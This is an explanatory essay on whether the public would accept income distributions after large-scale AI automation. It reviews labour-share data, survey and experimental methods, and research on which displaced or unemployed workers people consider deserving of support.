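# Public Legitimacy of Income Distribution after Large-Scale AI Automation

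## What makes an income distribution legitimate, and why would automation put it in doubt?

The distribution of income is who receives how much of what an economy produces. In rich countries, most adults get their income from their own job, the job of someone they live with, or a pension or benefit that depends on past work. If artificial intelligence (AI) came to do much of that work, money would have to reach households in some other way. There are several possible ways, but all of them need laws and taxes, which in a democracy last only while enough voters tolerate them. Any plan to replace lost wages therefore has to consider what people would accept as fair as well as what the economy could afford.

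### Two senses of legitimacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive concept of legitimacy, which concerns what people believe about an institution, from a normative one, which concerns whether the institution is actually justified. In the sociologist Max Weber's classic descriptive account, a regime is legitimate if the people who live under it believe in it. He thought this belief mattered because people who have faith in a social order behave more predictably than people who go along out of self-interest or habit. The philosopher John Rawls used the normative concept and held that legitimacy is a weaker demand than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still unjust.

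These writers were mainly discussing states, but the distinction also applies to incomes, because every distribution of income depends on property law, taxes and transfers that a state enforces. Surveys, experiments and elections can measure only descriptive legitimacy, which a distribution has when the public accepts it as fair enough to uphold. "Legitimacy" has this meaning from here on. Public acceptance doesn't make a distribution just, since a majority can accept it because they know little about it or because few people lose by it.

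A position between the two helps explain why automation threatens legitimacy. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power over people is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". Suppose most people believe that income should go to those who work or have worked. An economy with plenty of jobs can roughly meet that standard, but one that automation has left with few jobs can't, even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

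### How work justifies income

The simplest justification for an income is that it is a reward for the time, effort or skill a worker gave an employer.

Social insurance extends this idea to people who have stopped working. They paid in while they had a job, so the benefit looks like something they earned. *Which Duration of Unemployment Benefits is Perceived as Being Just* (Osiander, Senghaas and colleagues, 2022) describes the German rules of the time, which follow this logic closely. Employers and employees each paid half of a contribution worth 2.4% of the gross wage, up to a ceiling. To draw benefits, a person had to have worked at least twelve of the previous thirty months. Someone under fifty could then draw them for up to a year, and someone aged fifty-eight or over with a long record for up to two. The benefit was 60% of the last net wage, or 67% for parents with dependent children,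 an increase based on need rather than contributions.

The same scheme also required recipients to register as unemployed, look for a job and be available for one. A job-search rule gives the people who fund the benefits some assurance that recipients are trying to find work. Those who used up their entitlement could apply for means-tested support funded by general taxation. This support was often considerably lower and came with stricter obligations.

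When jobs become scarce, these justifications fail at different speeds, and the job-search rule probably fails first. If a hundred people compete for twenty vacancies, eighty will fail however hard they look. Officials can keep requiring applications, and voters may keep liking the requirement, but officials can no longer tell from rejected applications who is unwilling to work and who is unlucky.

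Contributory insurance fails young people who never find steady work, because they never qualify, and older workers who qualify but exhaust their entitlement during years of unemployment. Contributions can also cover benefits only when unemployment is brief and affects few people at a time. At a contribution rate of 2.4%, a benefit worth 60% of a wage uses up the contributions from twenty-five equal wages. The actual number is lower because the benefit is a share of net pay and the contribution is a share of gross pay. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), in *Milken-Harris Poll*, make a similar complaint about the American system, whose designers pictured workers who spent forty years with one employer and needed help only for brief layoffs and a short retirement.

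The idea of wages as a reward remains the most defensible, at least for people who still earn wages, but it doesn't establish what everyone else should live on. Their support could be based on need, but that is only one of five criteria researchers think people use to judge who deserves support, along with control, attitude, reciprocity and identity.

### The labour share

The labour share measures how much of an economy's income goes to workers before taxes and transfers. It is total pay, including benefits, divided by the value of output. If a firm adds $100,000 of value in a year and pays its staff $60,000, its labour share is 60%. If the firm then buys software, lets some people go, and adds $120,000 of value while paying $50,000, its labour share falls to about 42%. The rest goes mostly to the firm's owners and lenders.

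The labour share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what an hour of work produces, even if pay itself is rising. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labour share in American businesses outside farming was a preliminary 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, while hourly compensation after inflation had risen 1.0% over the year. On a different measure, which covers the whole economy, the share fell to 49.6%, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

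Most of the fall in workers' share of national income came before generative AI existed. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the bureau's measure stood at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Large-scale automation would push the share much lower, and so enlarge the part of national income that nobody can defend as a reward for work. It would also weaken public finances. Kornbluh and Rodney point out that the US government gets more of its revenue from labour income than from capital, so a shift towards capital would shrink the tax base just as more people needed help.

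### Where the labour market stands in late 2026

None of this has happened on a large scale yet. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from the 4.1% for October in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the drop to the labour force shrinking by about 178,000 people, and reports that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000.

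Companies attribute few layoffs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with 1.6 million layoffs of all kinds nationwide in September 2026 alone. Announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

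The count includes a job only if the employer publicly announced the layoff and blamed AI for it. It misses firms that stop hiring or let a team shrink as people leave, and weak hiring seems to be most of the trouble. Goldman's own model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June in the industries that AI affects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman expects one more year of low hiring and low firing before displacement grows, and that one of its economists thinks AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, regard AI as a "normal technology", and Narayanan expects the work of checking and supervising to grow as the core tasks shrink. Mass displacement is hypothetical for now, so the evidence on opinion comes mostly from people imagining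 something they haven't lived through.

### The policies on offer

Some proposals keep work as the main source of income. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job part of their old wage for a limited time, usually if they paid in beforehand and are looking for a new job. Retraining programmes offer publicly funded courses or apprenticeships that prepare workers for a different occupation. Under a job guarantee, the state promises paid work to anyone who cannot find a job, and either employs them itself or pays other organisations to do so.

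Other proposals weaken or remove the link between income and paid work. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no work requirement. A participation income is also cash, but the recipient must do something socially useful in return, such as caring for a relative, volunteering or studying; it need not be paid work. A citizens' dividend is an equal payment to each resident or citizen out of a publicly owned fund or asset. It can look just like a small UBI to the recipient, but people are entitled to it as part-owners of the fund or asset, and its size may rise and fall with the fund.

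A robot tax is a tax on the use of labour-replacing machines or software. It doesn't pay anybody by itself. Its supporters want it to raise money for one of the other policies, to slow automation, or to correct an imbalance in how labour and capital are taxed. Kornbluh and Rodney, citing work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, report that the tax system places a heavier burden on labour. Whether people like each policy is a separate question from what it would cost and how much lost income it could replace.

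### How researchers find out what people accept

If a government were considering paying $1,000 a month to workers who lose their jobs to AI, researchers could test public acceptance of the plan in several ways. The results would mean different things depending on the method.

The simplest way to measure public support for a plan is an opinion poll. Pollsters ask a sample of, say, 1,000 adults whether they support it. If 55% are in favour, 35% against and 10% unsure, net support is plus 20 points. With a random sample of that size, chance alone can move each percentage by about three points either way. The larger worry is what the poll asks. Kornbluh and Rodney, whose organisations ran the poll they write about, report that 80% of Americans want the government to start preparing "workforce transition programs" now. Respondents can agree with that without having to give anything up. The result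 shows broad goodwill, but not what people would sacrifice for such programmes or whether they would rather have something else.

A vignette experiment gives better evidence of people's reasons. Each respondent reads about a fictitious person and judges what that person should get. One version might describe Maria, a 50-year-old bookkeeper whose employer replaced her with an AI system, while in another she resigned because she was bored. A computer randomly assigns respondents to a version, which makes the two groups alike in other respects. If the first group thinks $900 a month is fair on average and the second $500, the $400 gap is therefore the effect of how Maria lost her job. Researchers usually vary several details at once. Osiander and colleagues asked members of the German labour force how long different jobseekers should be able to draw benefits. The jobseekers were 48, 52, 56 or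 60, and some had lost their job when the firm went bankrupt, others after often arriving late.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two profiles or policies whose features all vary at random. One plan might pay $1,000 to everyone, funded by income tax, while the other might pay $500 only to people who search for a job, funded by a tax on AI companies. After thousands of such choices, researchers can work out how much each feature matters. If respondents chose plans with a job-search rule 54% of the time and plans without one 46% of the time, the rule's average effect, across all combinations of the other features, would be to raise a plan's chance of being chosen by 8 percentage points.

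That number could arise even if most respondents leaned against the rule, so it doesn't show that 54% of people favour it. Suppose 30% of respondents feel strongly and always pick the plan with the rule when the rival lacks it, while the other 70% lean slightly against the rule and pick that plan only 40% of the time. The rule then wins 58% of those direct contests. In half of all pairs, though, both plans have the rule or neither does, so across all pairs, plans with the rule are chosen exactly 54% of the time and plans without it 46%. The effect also doesn't measure the level of support, because respondents have to choose a plan even if they dislike both.

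An information experiment tests whether information changes people's opinions. For example, a random half of the sample reads a forecast that AI will replace one job in ten, and then everyone answers the same question about the $1,000 plan. If support is 60% among those who read the forecast and 55% among the rest, reading it raised support by 5 percentage points. The effect may disappear within a month, and people's responses to a paragraph about job losses are weak evidence of how losing a job would change their opinions.

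The last tool is the randomized cash trial, which uses real money. Researchers might take 1,000 volunteers, draw lots, and pay 300 of them $1,000 a month for two years. Afterwards they compare those who were paid with those who weren't on work, health, spending and sometimes political views. Many such trials are guaranteed income pilots, temporary schemes that pay unconditional cash to a selected group, usually people on low incomes. Because a lottery decides who gets the money, a trial is good evidence of what cash does to recipients. It is much weaker evidence of what a permanent national scheme would do, since participants know the payments will stop and their neighbours don't get a tax bill for them. Researchers have to ask separately whether those neighbours approve.

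## How do people decide who deserves public support?

People with a view on whether the state should support someone out of work rarely know much about that person. They usually rely on a judgement of deservingness, meaning a judgement that a person or group ought to receive support. In *Who should get what, and why?*, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot (2000) proposed that this judgement depends on five criteria: control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need. Researchers call these the CARIN criteria.

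### The five criteria

People consider how much control a claimant has, which includes both whether he is to blame for needing support and whether he could get out of trouble. A bus driver who claims unemployment benefit will seem more deserving if the bus company closed his depot than if he resigned. He will seem less deserving if there are jobs nearby that he could do.

The attitude criterion is whether a claimant seems grateful and willing to comply. He might thank the official who handles his claim, or complain that the benefit is stingy. In *Disabled but not deserving?*, Baumberg Geiger (2021) describes gratitude as a substitute for repayment, since someone who hasn't earned a benefit can at least be thankful for it.

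Reciprocity is what Daniel has given or may give in future. Twenty years of contributions help his case, and so does looking for a job that would let him pay in again. Identity is how far the people judging him see him as "one of us". Researchers mostly study this through nationality and ethnicity. Need is how badly off he is. He needs the money more if he has three children and no savings than if he has a well-paid wife.

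The criteria can conflict. A 22-year-old who has never held a job for long may be much poorer than a 58-year-old who has paid off a mortgage, but the older person has paid in far more.

### The usual ranking

In *Immigrants, Welfare and Deservingness* (2005), van Oorschot compared public concern for four groups in 18 European countries, using a survey from 1999 and 2000. Nearly 24,000 people rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they felt about the living conditions of each group in their country. They felt most concern for elderly people, then for sick and disabled people, then for unemployed people, and least for immigrants. This order held in 13 countries, and in the other five the first two groups tied. It also held among men and women and at every level of income and education. Unemployed respondents differed slightly, with equal concern for unemployed people and for sick and disabled people.

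The criteria explain this ranking fairly well. Nobody can help getting old, most old people have worked, and most people hope to reach old age themselves. Immigrants are likely to score low on the identity criterion, and many people assume they have paid in less.

Concern isn't quite the same as deservingness, since people might worry about the old because they think pensions are too low. But van Oorschot noted that European states already protected the old and the sick better than the other two groups, which ought to have made people worry about them less. The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. About 29% of respondents gave immigrants and elderly people the same score, and 4% scored immigrants higher.

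In a later analysis of the same survey, van Oorschot (2006) found that people were more selective about whom they would help in poorer countries, in countries with less trust, and in countries with lower unemployment. The unemployment finding matters for automation because people can easily suppose that anybody without a job isn't trying when jobs are plentiful, but mass unemployment would make that harder to believe. However, the study compared different countries at one time, so it doesn't establish that opinion would soften within a country as its jobs disappeared.

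### A quick judgement about effort

*Who Deserves Help?* (Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues, 2012) traces people's criteria for deserving support to the problem of sharing food in small groups of hunter-gatherers. A hunter might catch nothing for days and then kill more than one family could eat. Sharing spread the risk, but it exposed those who shared to people who took without giving. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who helped the unlucky and turned away the cheats. Effort was a better way to tell the two apart than the amount of food somebody brought home, because a hard-working hunter could have a run of bad luck.

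According to what political scientists call the deservingness heuristic, people feel compassion for a needy person who seems to be trying and anger at one who seems to be avoiding work. In four studies that included Americans and Danes, Petersen and colleagues found that beliefs about how hard recipients were looking for work affected opinions on welfare through these two emotions, independently of the respondent's ideology.

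*Social Welfare and Evolved Intuitions about Helping* (Petersen, 2014) describes a test of whether people think about the welfare state the way they think about helping a friend. Americans and Danes read about people who had received help from a friend or from the government. Some recipients were lazy, while others had been unlucky and were making an effort. A memory test then showed which facts participants had used to tell the recipients apart. In both countries, participants kept track of who was lazy and who was unlucky, and stopped paying attention to where the help came from.

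Resentment of free riders is easier to establish than its evolutionary origin. People everywhere might have learned it because every society so far has needed somebody to do the work. If so, they might eventually learn a different attitude in an economy that needed much less work, whereas an evolved instinct would take far longer to change. Either way, the resentment is widespread. In 48 of the 49 countries whose survey data Petersen and colleagues examined, people who blamed poverty on laziness were more likely to oppose government efforts to reduce it.

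### Where left and right differ

Much of the disagreement between Americans and Danes about welfare seems to be about what claimants are like. *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2014) reports an experiment with about 1,000 people in each country. Each participant read one of three descriptions of a man on welfare. The first gave no details. In the second, he had always worked, had lost his job because of an injury at work and was keen to find another. In the third, he was lazy and couldn't be bothered to look for work. Participants then said whether the rules should be stricter for people like him. Americans were harsher than Danes when the description gave no details, but there was no statistically detectable difference between the countries for either of the fuller descriptions.

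Something similar may be true of ideology. Petersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which egalitarians and their opponents disagreed about welfare recipients in the abstract, but not about specific recipients.

In a 2017 survey reported by Baumberg Geiger, about 4,000 people in Britain and Norway rated how much various claimants deserved government support, from 0 to 10. Britons and Norwegians reacted almost identically to facts about an unemployed claimant, although Norwegians gave ratings about 0.8 points higher whatever the facts were. Left-wing respondents rated the least deserving unemployed people 1.3 points higher than right-wing respondents did, and the most deserving 0.5 points higher. So both sides respond to the same facts, but the right penalises people more for unfavourable ones and still rates claimants somewhat lower when they have done nothing wrong.

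### Testing the criteria separately

CARIN is hard to test because the criteria overlap. An unemployed man who applies for jobs shows a good attitude, but he is also trying to contribute again, which counts as reciprocity. Some researchers have also used job search to measure control. If people would give more to claimants who look for work, it isn't clear which criterion explains why.

In *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*, Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the criteria for deservingness. They limited the attitude criterion to expressions of gratitude and the reciprocity criterion to past contributions. They put present attempts to contribute, such as job search or volunteering, under a new criterion called effort.

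Three vignette experiments followed in late 2019. The first was a trial run with 334 Americans from an online work platform, who were younger and more educated than the public. The main experiments recruited 360 Americans and 400 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each respondent read descriptions of eight unemployed men and decided what percentage of his former salary each man should receive. Every man was 35 and had earned an average income, but the other details varied at random.

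| Criterion | What varied | Effect on the benefit people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | His company had to lay off workers, or he resigned | About 10 percentage points lower if he resigned |
| Effort | No job search, or from one to six applications a week | About 10 points lower if he wasn't looking |
| Reciprocity | One, two, four or eight years of contributions | Compared with one year, higher for eight years in both countries and for four years only in the US; no clear gain from two |
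| Identity | Country of birth | In Germany, lower for men born in Italy, Romania or Morocco, but not Austria; in the US, lower for men born in Canada, Vietnam or Pakistan, but not Mexico |
| Need | No dependants, a partner, or a partner and one or three children | Clearly higher only with a partner and three children |
| Attitude | Thankful for "generous aid", or sees benefits as something he has earned | No significant effect in Germany; a small, barely significant one in the US |

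For a man who used to earn $3,000 a month, ten points is $300 a month. If the effects add together, he would get about $600 a month less if he had resigned and wasn't looking for work than if he had been laid off and was looking.

Some of the other results are less reliable. It is odd that Americans would penalise Canadians and not Mexicans, and with only 360 respondents, the estimates for single countries of birth are imprecise. The results for dependants also changed somewhat when the analysis adjusted for respondents' own characteristics.

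Knotz and colleagues conclude that people respond to what claimants do and largely ignore what they say. They propose replacing CARIN with NICER, which stands for need, identity, control, effort and reciprocity. In both the US and Germany, a statistical model with these five criteria fitted the answers better than one with CARIN's five. Adding gratitude improved the fit slightly in the US but made no real difference in Germany.

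Gratitude may still affect who people think deserves support. The ungrateful man in the experiment saw his benefit as an entitlement he had earned "by paying taxes", which reminded respondents that he had contributed and could have cancelled out a penalty for ingratitude. The experiment also included only men who had paid in for at least a year. If gratitude is a substitute for contributions, it should matter most for people who have never made any.

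The distinction between effort and reciprocity seems more useful, especially for automation. A 55-year-old who worked for thirty years and has stopped looking for a job scores high on reciprocity and low on effort. The opposite is true of a graduate who keeps applying but has never had a job. Under the old definitions, both would have had a mixed score on reciprocity, with no way to tell why.

In Baumberg Geiger's British and Norwegian survey, an unemployed person sacked for misconduct scored 2.0 points lower out of 10 than one who was blameless. Someone with a steady work history scored 0.6 points higher than someone with a weak one. Graduates who could have found work scored 1.1 points lower than graduates with no jobs in their local area, though for people with little education the difference was only 0.5. Scarce jobs therefore count in a claimant's favour, but experiments about workers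 displaced by technology are a more direct test of how people would judge those who lose their jobs to AI.

Judgments of need can depend on more than how many dependants someone has. *Need, Compassion, and Support for Social Welfare* (Delton, Petersen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes being poor from suddenly becoming poorer, for example by losing a job. In four studies, each independently raised compassion and support for welfare. As a result, people who had suddenly become much poorer could seem more deserving than people who had less. That might make it easier to win support for laid-off professionals than for people who were already poor before automation, even if the second group needed the money more.

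### Race and immigration

In the United States, debate about identity and welfare has mostly focused on race. The political scientist Martin Gilens argued in the 1990s that many white Americans opposed welfare because they pictured its recipients as black and believed that black people were lazy. If he was right, identity matters partly because it affects how people judge claimants on the other criteria, such as effort. White voters who held this stereotype would assume that a black claimant wasn't trying, and would believe they were objecting to idleness rather than race.

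Van Oorschot describes related findings by the economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser. American states with larger black populations paid lower benefits under what was then the main cash programme for poor families, and had weaker public support for welfare. States differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that race was the cause. Alesina and Glaeser also found that countries with more racial diversity tended to spend less on welfare. But this link disappeared when another researcher repeated the analysis for rich countries other than the United States, which suggests that the American pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

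The evidence for a penalty for minority or foreign origin is more consistent when people judge individual claimants. Baumberg Geiger analysed a survey experiment from nine rich countries in which people read about someone with symptoms of asthma, depression or schizophrenia. They were 3.6 percentage points more likely to favour disability benefits if the person belonged to the country's ethnic majority. The illness had a much larger effect, with symptoms of schizophrenia raising support by 10.2 points compared with asthma. A review of research on unemployment benefits by Osiander and colleagues cites a Dutch experiment in which foreign origin was one of the three factors that mattered most, along with control and reciprocity, and a German one in which respondents were more generous to claimants with German-sounding names.

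These penalties vary by country. In van Oorschot's survey, the gap in concern between elderly people and immigrants was about 0.6 points in Spain and 1.8 in Hungary, and it tended to be smaller in countries with more foreign-born citizens. The gap had no clear relation to a country's welfare spending.

### When job loss was nobody's fault

The COVID-19 pandemic put millions of people out of work, clearly through no fault of their own. That makes it a useful comparison for mass job loss from AI, although the pandemic was temporary and disrupted almost everyone's life at once.

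*Who deserves what and why during the COVID‐19 pandemic* (Crabtree and Wehde, 2022) applied the CARIN criteria to American programmes in a survey of 1,650 people in spring 2021. A random half rated recipients of traditional programmes such as food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The other half rated recipients of pandemic help, including stimulus cheques and special unemployment assistance. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 6, where higher scores meant more deserving and 3.5 was neutral.

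Respondents blamed pandemic recipients less. They scored 4.4 on control, against 4.0 for people on traditional programmes. On identity the scores were 3.9 and 3.4. Pandemic recipients also did better on gratitude and on contributing to the programmes they benefited from, but their score for gratitude was only about neutral, and for contributing it was slightly below neutral, at 3.4. (A mistake in the survey meant that everyone rated need for the traditional group only.)

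Respondents could accept that people weren't to blame and still doubt that those people were contributing their share. This could become a serious problem for people who live on transfers for years because of automation, even if nobody blames them for losing their jobs.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blamelessness. Stimulus cheques went to much of the population, so many respondents were rating a group that included themselves, and that alone could have raised the scores. Without a matching survey from before the pandemic, it is also impossible to tell whether the crisis made Americans kinder to people on ordinary welfare.

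### From individual claimants to whole programmes

*Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary* describes an experiment in which participants could give money they had earned to recipients with different incomes and levels of effort. When the recipient's effort was clear, most participants' choices fitted a model in which people respond to both need and effort, although participants differed in how much effort mattered to them. Need and effort therefore seem to affect what people do with their own money as well as what they say in surveys, where their answers cost them nothing.

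Judgements about individuals are less certain to carry over to programmes. Crabtree and Wehde also asked respondents how strongly they supported continuing pandemic welfare, on another six-point scale. When other ratings were equal, people who scored recipients one point higher on control were about 0.35 points more supportive. The difference was 0.18 points for gratitude and roughly zero for contributions. Together, the ratings of control, gratitude, contributions and identity accounted for only about 18% of the variation in support.

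Even that link might partly run in the other direction. Respondents gave their opinion of the policy before they rated the recipients, and someone who has just endorsed a programme may want to rate its recipients favourably. The result for gratitude also seems to contradict Knotz and colleagues' findings, but the survey couldn't separate the criteria as cleanly as their experiments did. Ratings of gratitude and contributions were correlated at 0.58, perhaps in part because only those two questions were worded negatively.

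Some evidence comes from actual policy. Knotz and colleagues note that governments that place stricter obligations on unemployed people typically start with the young and often exempt older workers, as the usual judgements of deservingness would predict.

Judgements about individual claimants are hard to extend to whole programmes, mainly because voters don't have a description of each recipient. They have to imagine a typical one, and in Aarøe and Petersen's experiment Americans and Danes disagreed about what that person was like. Opinion can therefore change quickly when people start picturing somebody else. Baumberg Geiger gives the example of benefit reforms under the Swedish prime minister Fredrik Reinfeldt, which lost their initial public support once people realised that the changes affected cancer patients.

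Some programmes depend less on judgements about who deserves help. According to Baumberg Geiger, deservingness matters less when people think recipients have earned a benefit. The political scientist Christian Albrekt Larsen, whose work Baumberg Geiger cites, argues that people debate who deserves help when benefits are selective, but not when they are universal. A universal payment for people without work would still need voters' support when it was introduced, and voters would know that some of the money was going to people who weren't looking for a job.

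## Are workers displaced by AI seen as more deserving than other unemployed people?

Experiments suggest that people would treat workers who lose their jobs to AI well, but no better than workers whose employer moved abroad or closed because of bad management. One might expect the public to be especially generous to an accountant whose firm buys software to do her work, since she didn't resign or slack off and couldn't have stopped the purchase. Such extra generosity would give a programme for workers like her an advantage if voters judge programmes by the recipients they picture.

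### Does it matter what took the job?

The most direct test is in *Automation versus openness*, a study of 3,100 working-age people in Spain's labour force in late 2018. ("Openness" here means exposure to trade and offshoring.) Respondents compared two hypothetical unemployed people and chose which should have priority for a guaranteed income, a monthly benefit with no time limit for people on low incomes. The candidates' gender, age, education, income and reason for losing their last job varied at random. Some had lost their jobs to robots or software. Others had worked for a company that moved production to China or Portugal, failed to compete with foreign products, or closed because of bad management. The rest had lost their jobs because they fell ill or were unproductive.

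Losing a job to technology raised a candidate's chance of selection by about 20 percentage points compared with losing it through low productivity. That is roughly the advantage a middle-aged candidate had over a young one. But offshoring, foreign competition and bad management raised it by about as much, and the differences between these effects were not statistically significant. Candidates who lost their jobs through illness received the most support. People apparently care whether workers are to blame for losing their jobs, but when they aren't, the cause makes little difference.

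The same survey included a vignette experiment. Respondents read about a company in Spain that was dismissing almost all its workers and moving production to another Spanish region, to Portugal or to China. The new site would either hire new staff or run entirely on robots. Respondents then said whether they favoured three government measures, each described as having economic costs. Across all versions, about 79% favoured training for the dismissed workers, 57% favoured compensation and 51% wanted the government to stop the company.

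Support for training and compensation didn't measurably depend on whether people or robots took over the work. The cause did affect whether people wanted the government to intervene to stop the company. When the company was hiring new workers elsewhere in Spain, 48% wanted intervention, compared with 55% when the new workers were Portuguese and 57% when they were Chinese. Moving abroad to use robots didn't raise support for intervention in the same way.

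Only about 520 people read each version, so a difference of up to about six points between two versions could be chance, and the experiment may have missed a little extra sympathy for workers replaced by robots. The company also relocated in every version, and none described a company introducing machines at an existing workplace, which is how most people would lose work to AI.

An American experiment seems to contradict the Spanish results. In *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022) described a worker who had lost a job to technology, a foreign worker or another American. Respondents blamed the worker less for losing the job to technology or a foreign worker than to another American, and this perception of fault helped explain their support for unemployment benefits.

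The results probably differ because the studies compared technology with different causes of job loss. If a firm replaces one American with another, people may suspect that the first wasn't very good at the job. If it dismisses nearly everybody, as in the Spanish vignettes, individual performance can't explain the dismissals. Layoffs caused by AI could resemble either case. A firm that closes its whole accounts department gives people no reason to blame the staff, but a firm that uses AI to cut its accountants from ten to three has to choose whom to keep, and the other seven may look like the weakest.

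### Sympathy can turn into tariffs

People can agree that a worker deserves help but prefer a government response that wouldn't replace her wages. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) showed about 5,700 Americans a news story about a garment plant. In the control version, the plant announced its plans for the year. In the other versions, it faced closure, with 900 jobs at risk, and the researchers randomly varied the reason. Respondents chose one response for the federal government: do nothing, give financial assistance such as unemployment pay or training, or restrict garment imports.

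| Story about the plant | Chose import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure | 10% |
| Management mistakes | 12% |
| New technology | 16% |
| Falling demand | 17% |
| Outsourcing to France | 25% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 31% |

Financial assistance was the most popular choice in the control group, at 68%. Only the story about management mistakes clearly raised that figure. The technology story may have raised it by a few points, but the result was on the edge of statistical significance. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people didn't want to reward bad managers with import restrictions, which protect the employer as well as the staff.

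The stories about outsourcing reduced support for financial assistance. This doesn't show that Americans thought those workers less deserving, because respondents who chose import restrictions could not also choose assistance. In Spain, where respondents could approve of every measure, offshoring didn't reduce support for compensation.

The story about automation raised demand for import restrictions, even though a tariff on foreign clothes doesn't stop an American factory from buying machines. Among Donald Trump's supporters, 25% of those given the story chose restrictions, compared with 17% of the control group. The share hardly changed among Hillary Clinton's firm supporters.

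One explanation, from *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023), is that Americans like technology even though they worry about losing jobs to it, so they try to protect domestic workers through policies against outsiders instead. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) adds that economic nationalists hesitate to regulate high-tech automation because regulation could hold back industries in which their country excels. American AI companies would fit that description. If these explanations are right, a wave of AI layoffs could increase support for trade or immigration restrictions but do little to increase support for benefits.

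### Experiments that name AI

The Spanish study and the garment-plant experiment both took place in 2018, before ChatGPT was released, and many respondents probably pictured factory robots. Newer experiments that mention AI have mostly measured attitudes toward policies or politics rather than views on how much a particular worker deserves.

Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* describes a study that asked 6,000 people to evaluate possible responses to economic scenarios involving either AI or offshoring. Retraining was the top choice in both countries, whichever party people supported. Tighter regulation came second and a larger safety net third. The popularity of retraining matches the Spanish results, but it is ambiguous evidence about deservingness. People might support retraining because they think displaced workers deserve a new career, or because they don't want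 to pay those workers' living costs for long. The political scientist Beatrice Magistro, who worked on the study, points out that people also disagree about what retraining means. It could teach workers to use AI or prepare them for jobs that AI affects less.

Respondents who expected AI to make workers more productive tended to favour retraining and social insurance, while those who expected it to replace workers were more inclined towards robot taxes and immigration restrictions. So the people who consider mass displacement most likely aren't necessarily the strongest supporters of cash support for displaced workers.

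Two other studies measured political reactions. McGill University reports an experiment in which 3,500 Americans read that 1,000 people were losing their jobs through automation, offshoring or bankruptcy. Respondents expected political intervention when the cause was automation or offshoring, but not when it was bankruptcy. Researchers in Vienna and Munich found that people who see AI as destroying jobs become less satisfied with democracy, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Neither result shows that people would pay a worker more because AI took her job. Repeating the Spanish conjoint experiment with AI among the causes would test this much better.

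### The penalty for having a degree

Industrial robots mostly replaced people in routine manual jobs, but AI can also do the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers. These workers often have degrees, which seem to make others see them as less deserving of help.

*Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education* (Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,916 Americans in October 2024. Respondents saw pairs of workers who had recently lost full-time jobs paying about $60,000 a year, and chose which one should receive more government income assistance. The workers differed at random in age, gender, parents' social class and whether they had a college degree. Having a degree lowered a worker's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. Respondents also gave graduates lower scores when they rated each worker separately from 0 to 10, so the penalty didn't arise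 only because they had to choose.

Respondents seem to have penalised graduates because they thought graduates could easily find another job and so needed less help. The results fit this explanation much better than the idea that people blame non-graduates for failing to get qualifications, which would favour graduates. The penalty was more than twice as large among respondents who agreed most strongly that graduates find new jobs more easily. Graduates also penalised other graduates, though less than non-graduates did, so resentment of a different social group can't be the whole explanation. Parents' class had an even larger effect, with workers from upper-class families losing about 40 points compared with those from lower-class families. Neither group was to blame for losing their jobs, but workers with rich parents presumably had someone to fall back on.

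Diessner and colleagues also showed a random half of the sample a short text about computers, smartphones and email. According to the text, these technologies had greatly improved graduates' job prospects and considerably worsened everyone else's. Reading it increased the penalty by a further 2.6 points.

The researchers see this as more evidence that people think graduates need less help, but the text had no statistically significant effect on the belief that graduates find new jobs more easily. It had a much clearer effect on the belief that graduates had gained most from the technology, so some respondents may have felt that graduates had already had their share. The order of the questions may also partly explain the link between the penalty and beliefs about job prospects. Respondents gave their beliefs after making their choices, and someone who has just passed over several graduates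 has a reason to say that graduates will find work easily.

AI was deliberately left out of the text because economists didn't yet agree on which workers it would help or harm. If AI makes it hard for graduates to find work, the penalty should shrink as people notice. Baumberg Geiger's survey suggests that people would respond this way, since a lack of local jobs raised the perceived deservingness of unemployed graduates more than that of people with little education.

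But Diessner and colleagues point out that beliefs about who benefits from technology may change slowly. Graduates who lose their jobs early would be in the worst position, because they would be out of work while most people still assumed they could easily find something else. By early 2026, nearly 37% of unemployed Americans already had a four-year degree, the highest share on record. If people instead penalise graduates because computers made them better off, they might not feel much sympathy for graduates when they hear bad news about AI, at least until graduates had lost as much as they were thought to have gained.

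Every worker in the experiment had earned about the same salary, so the results don't show how people would judge a lawyer who used to make $200,000. Her income would have fallen much further, which tends to attract compassion, but she would probably also have more savings.

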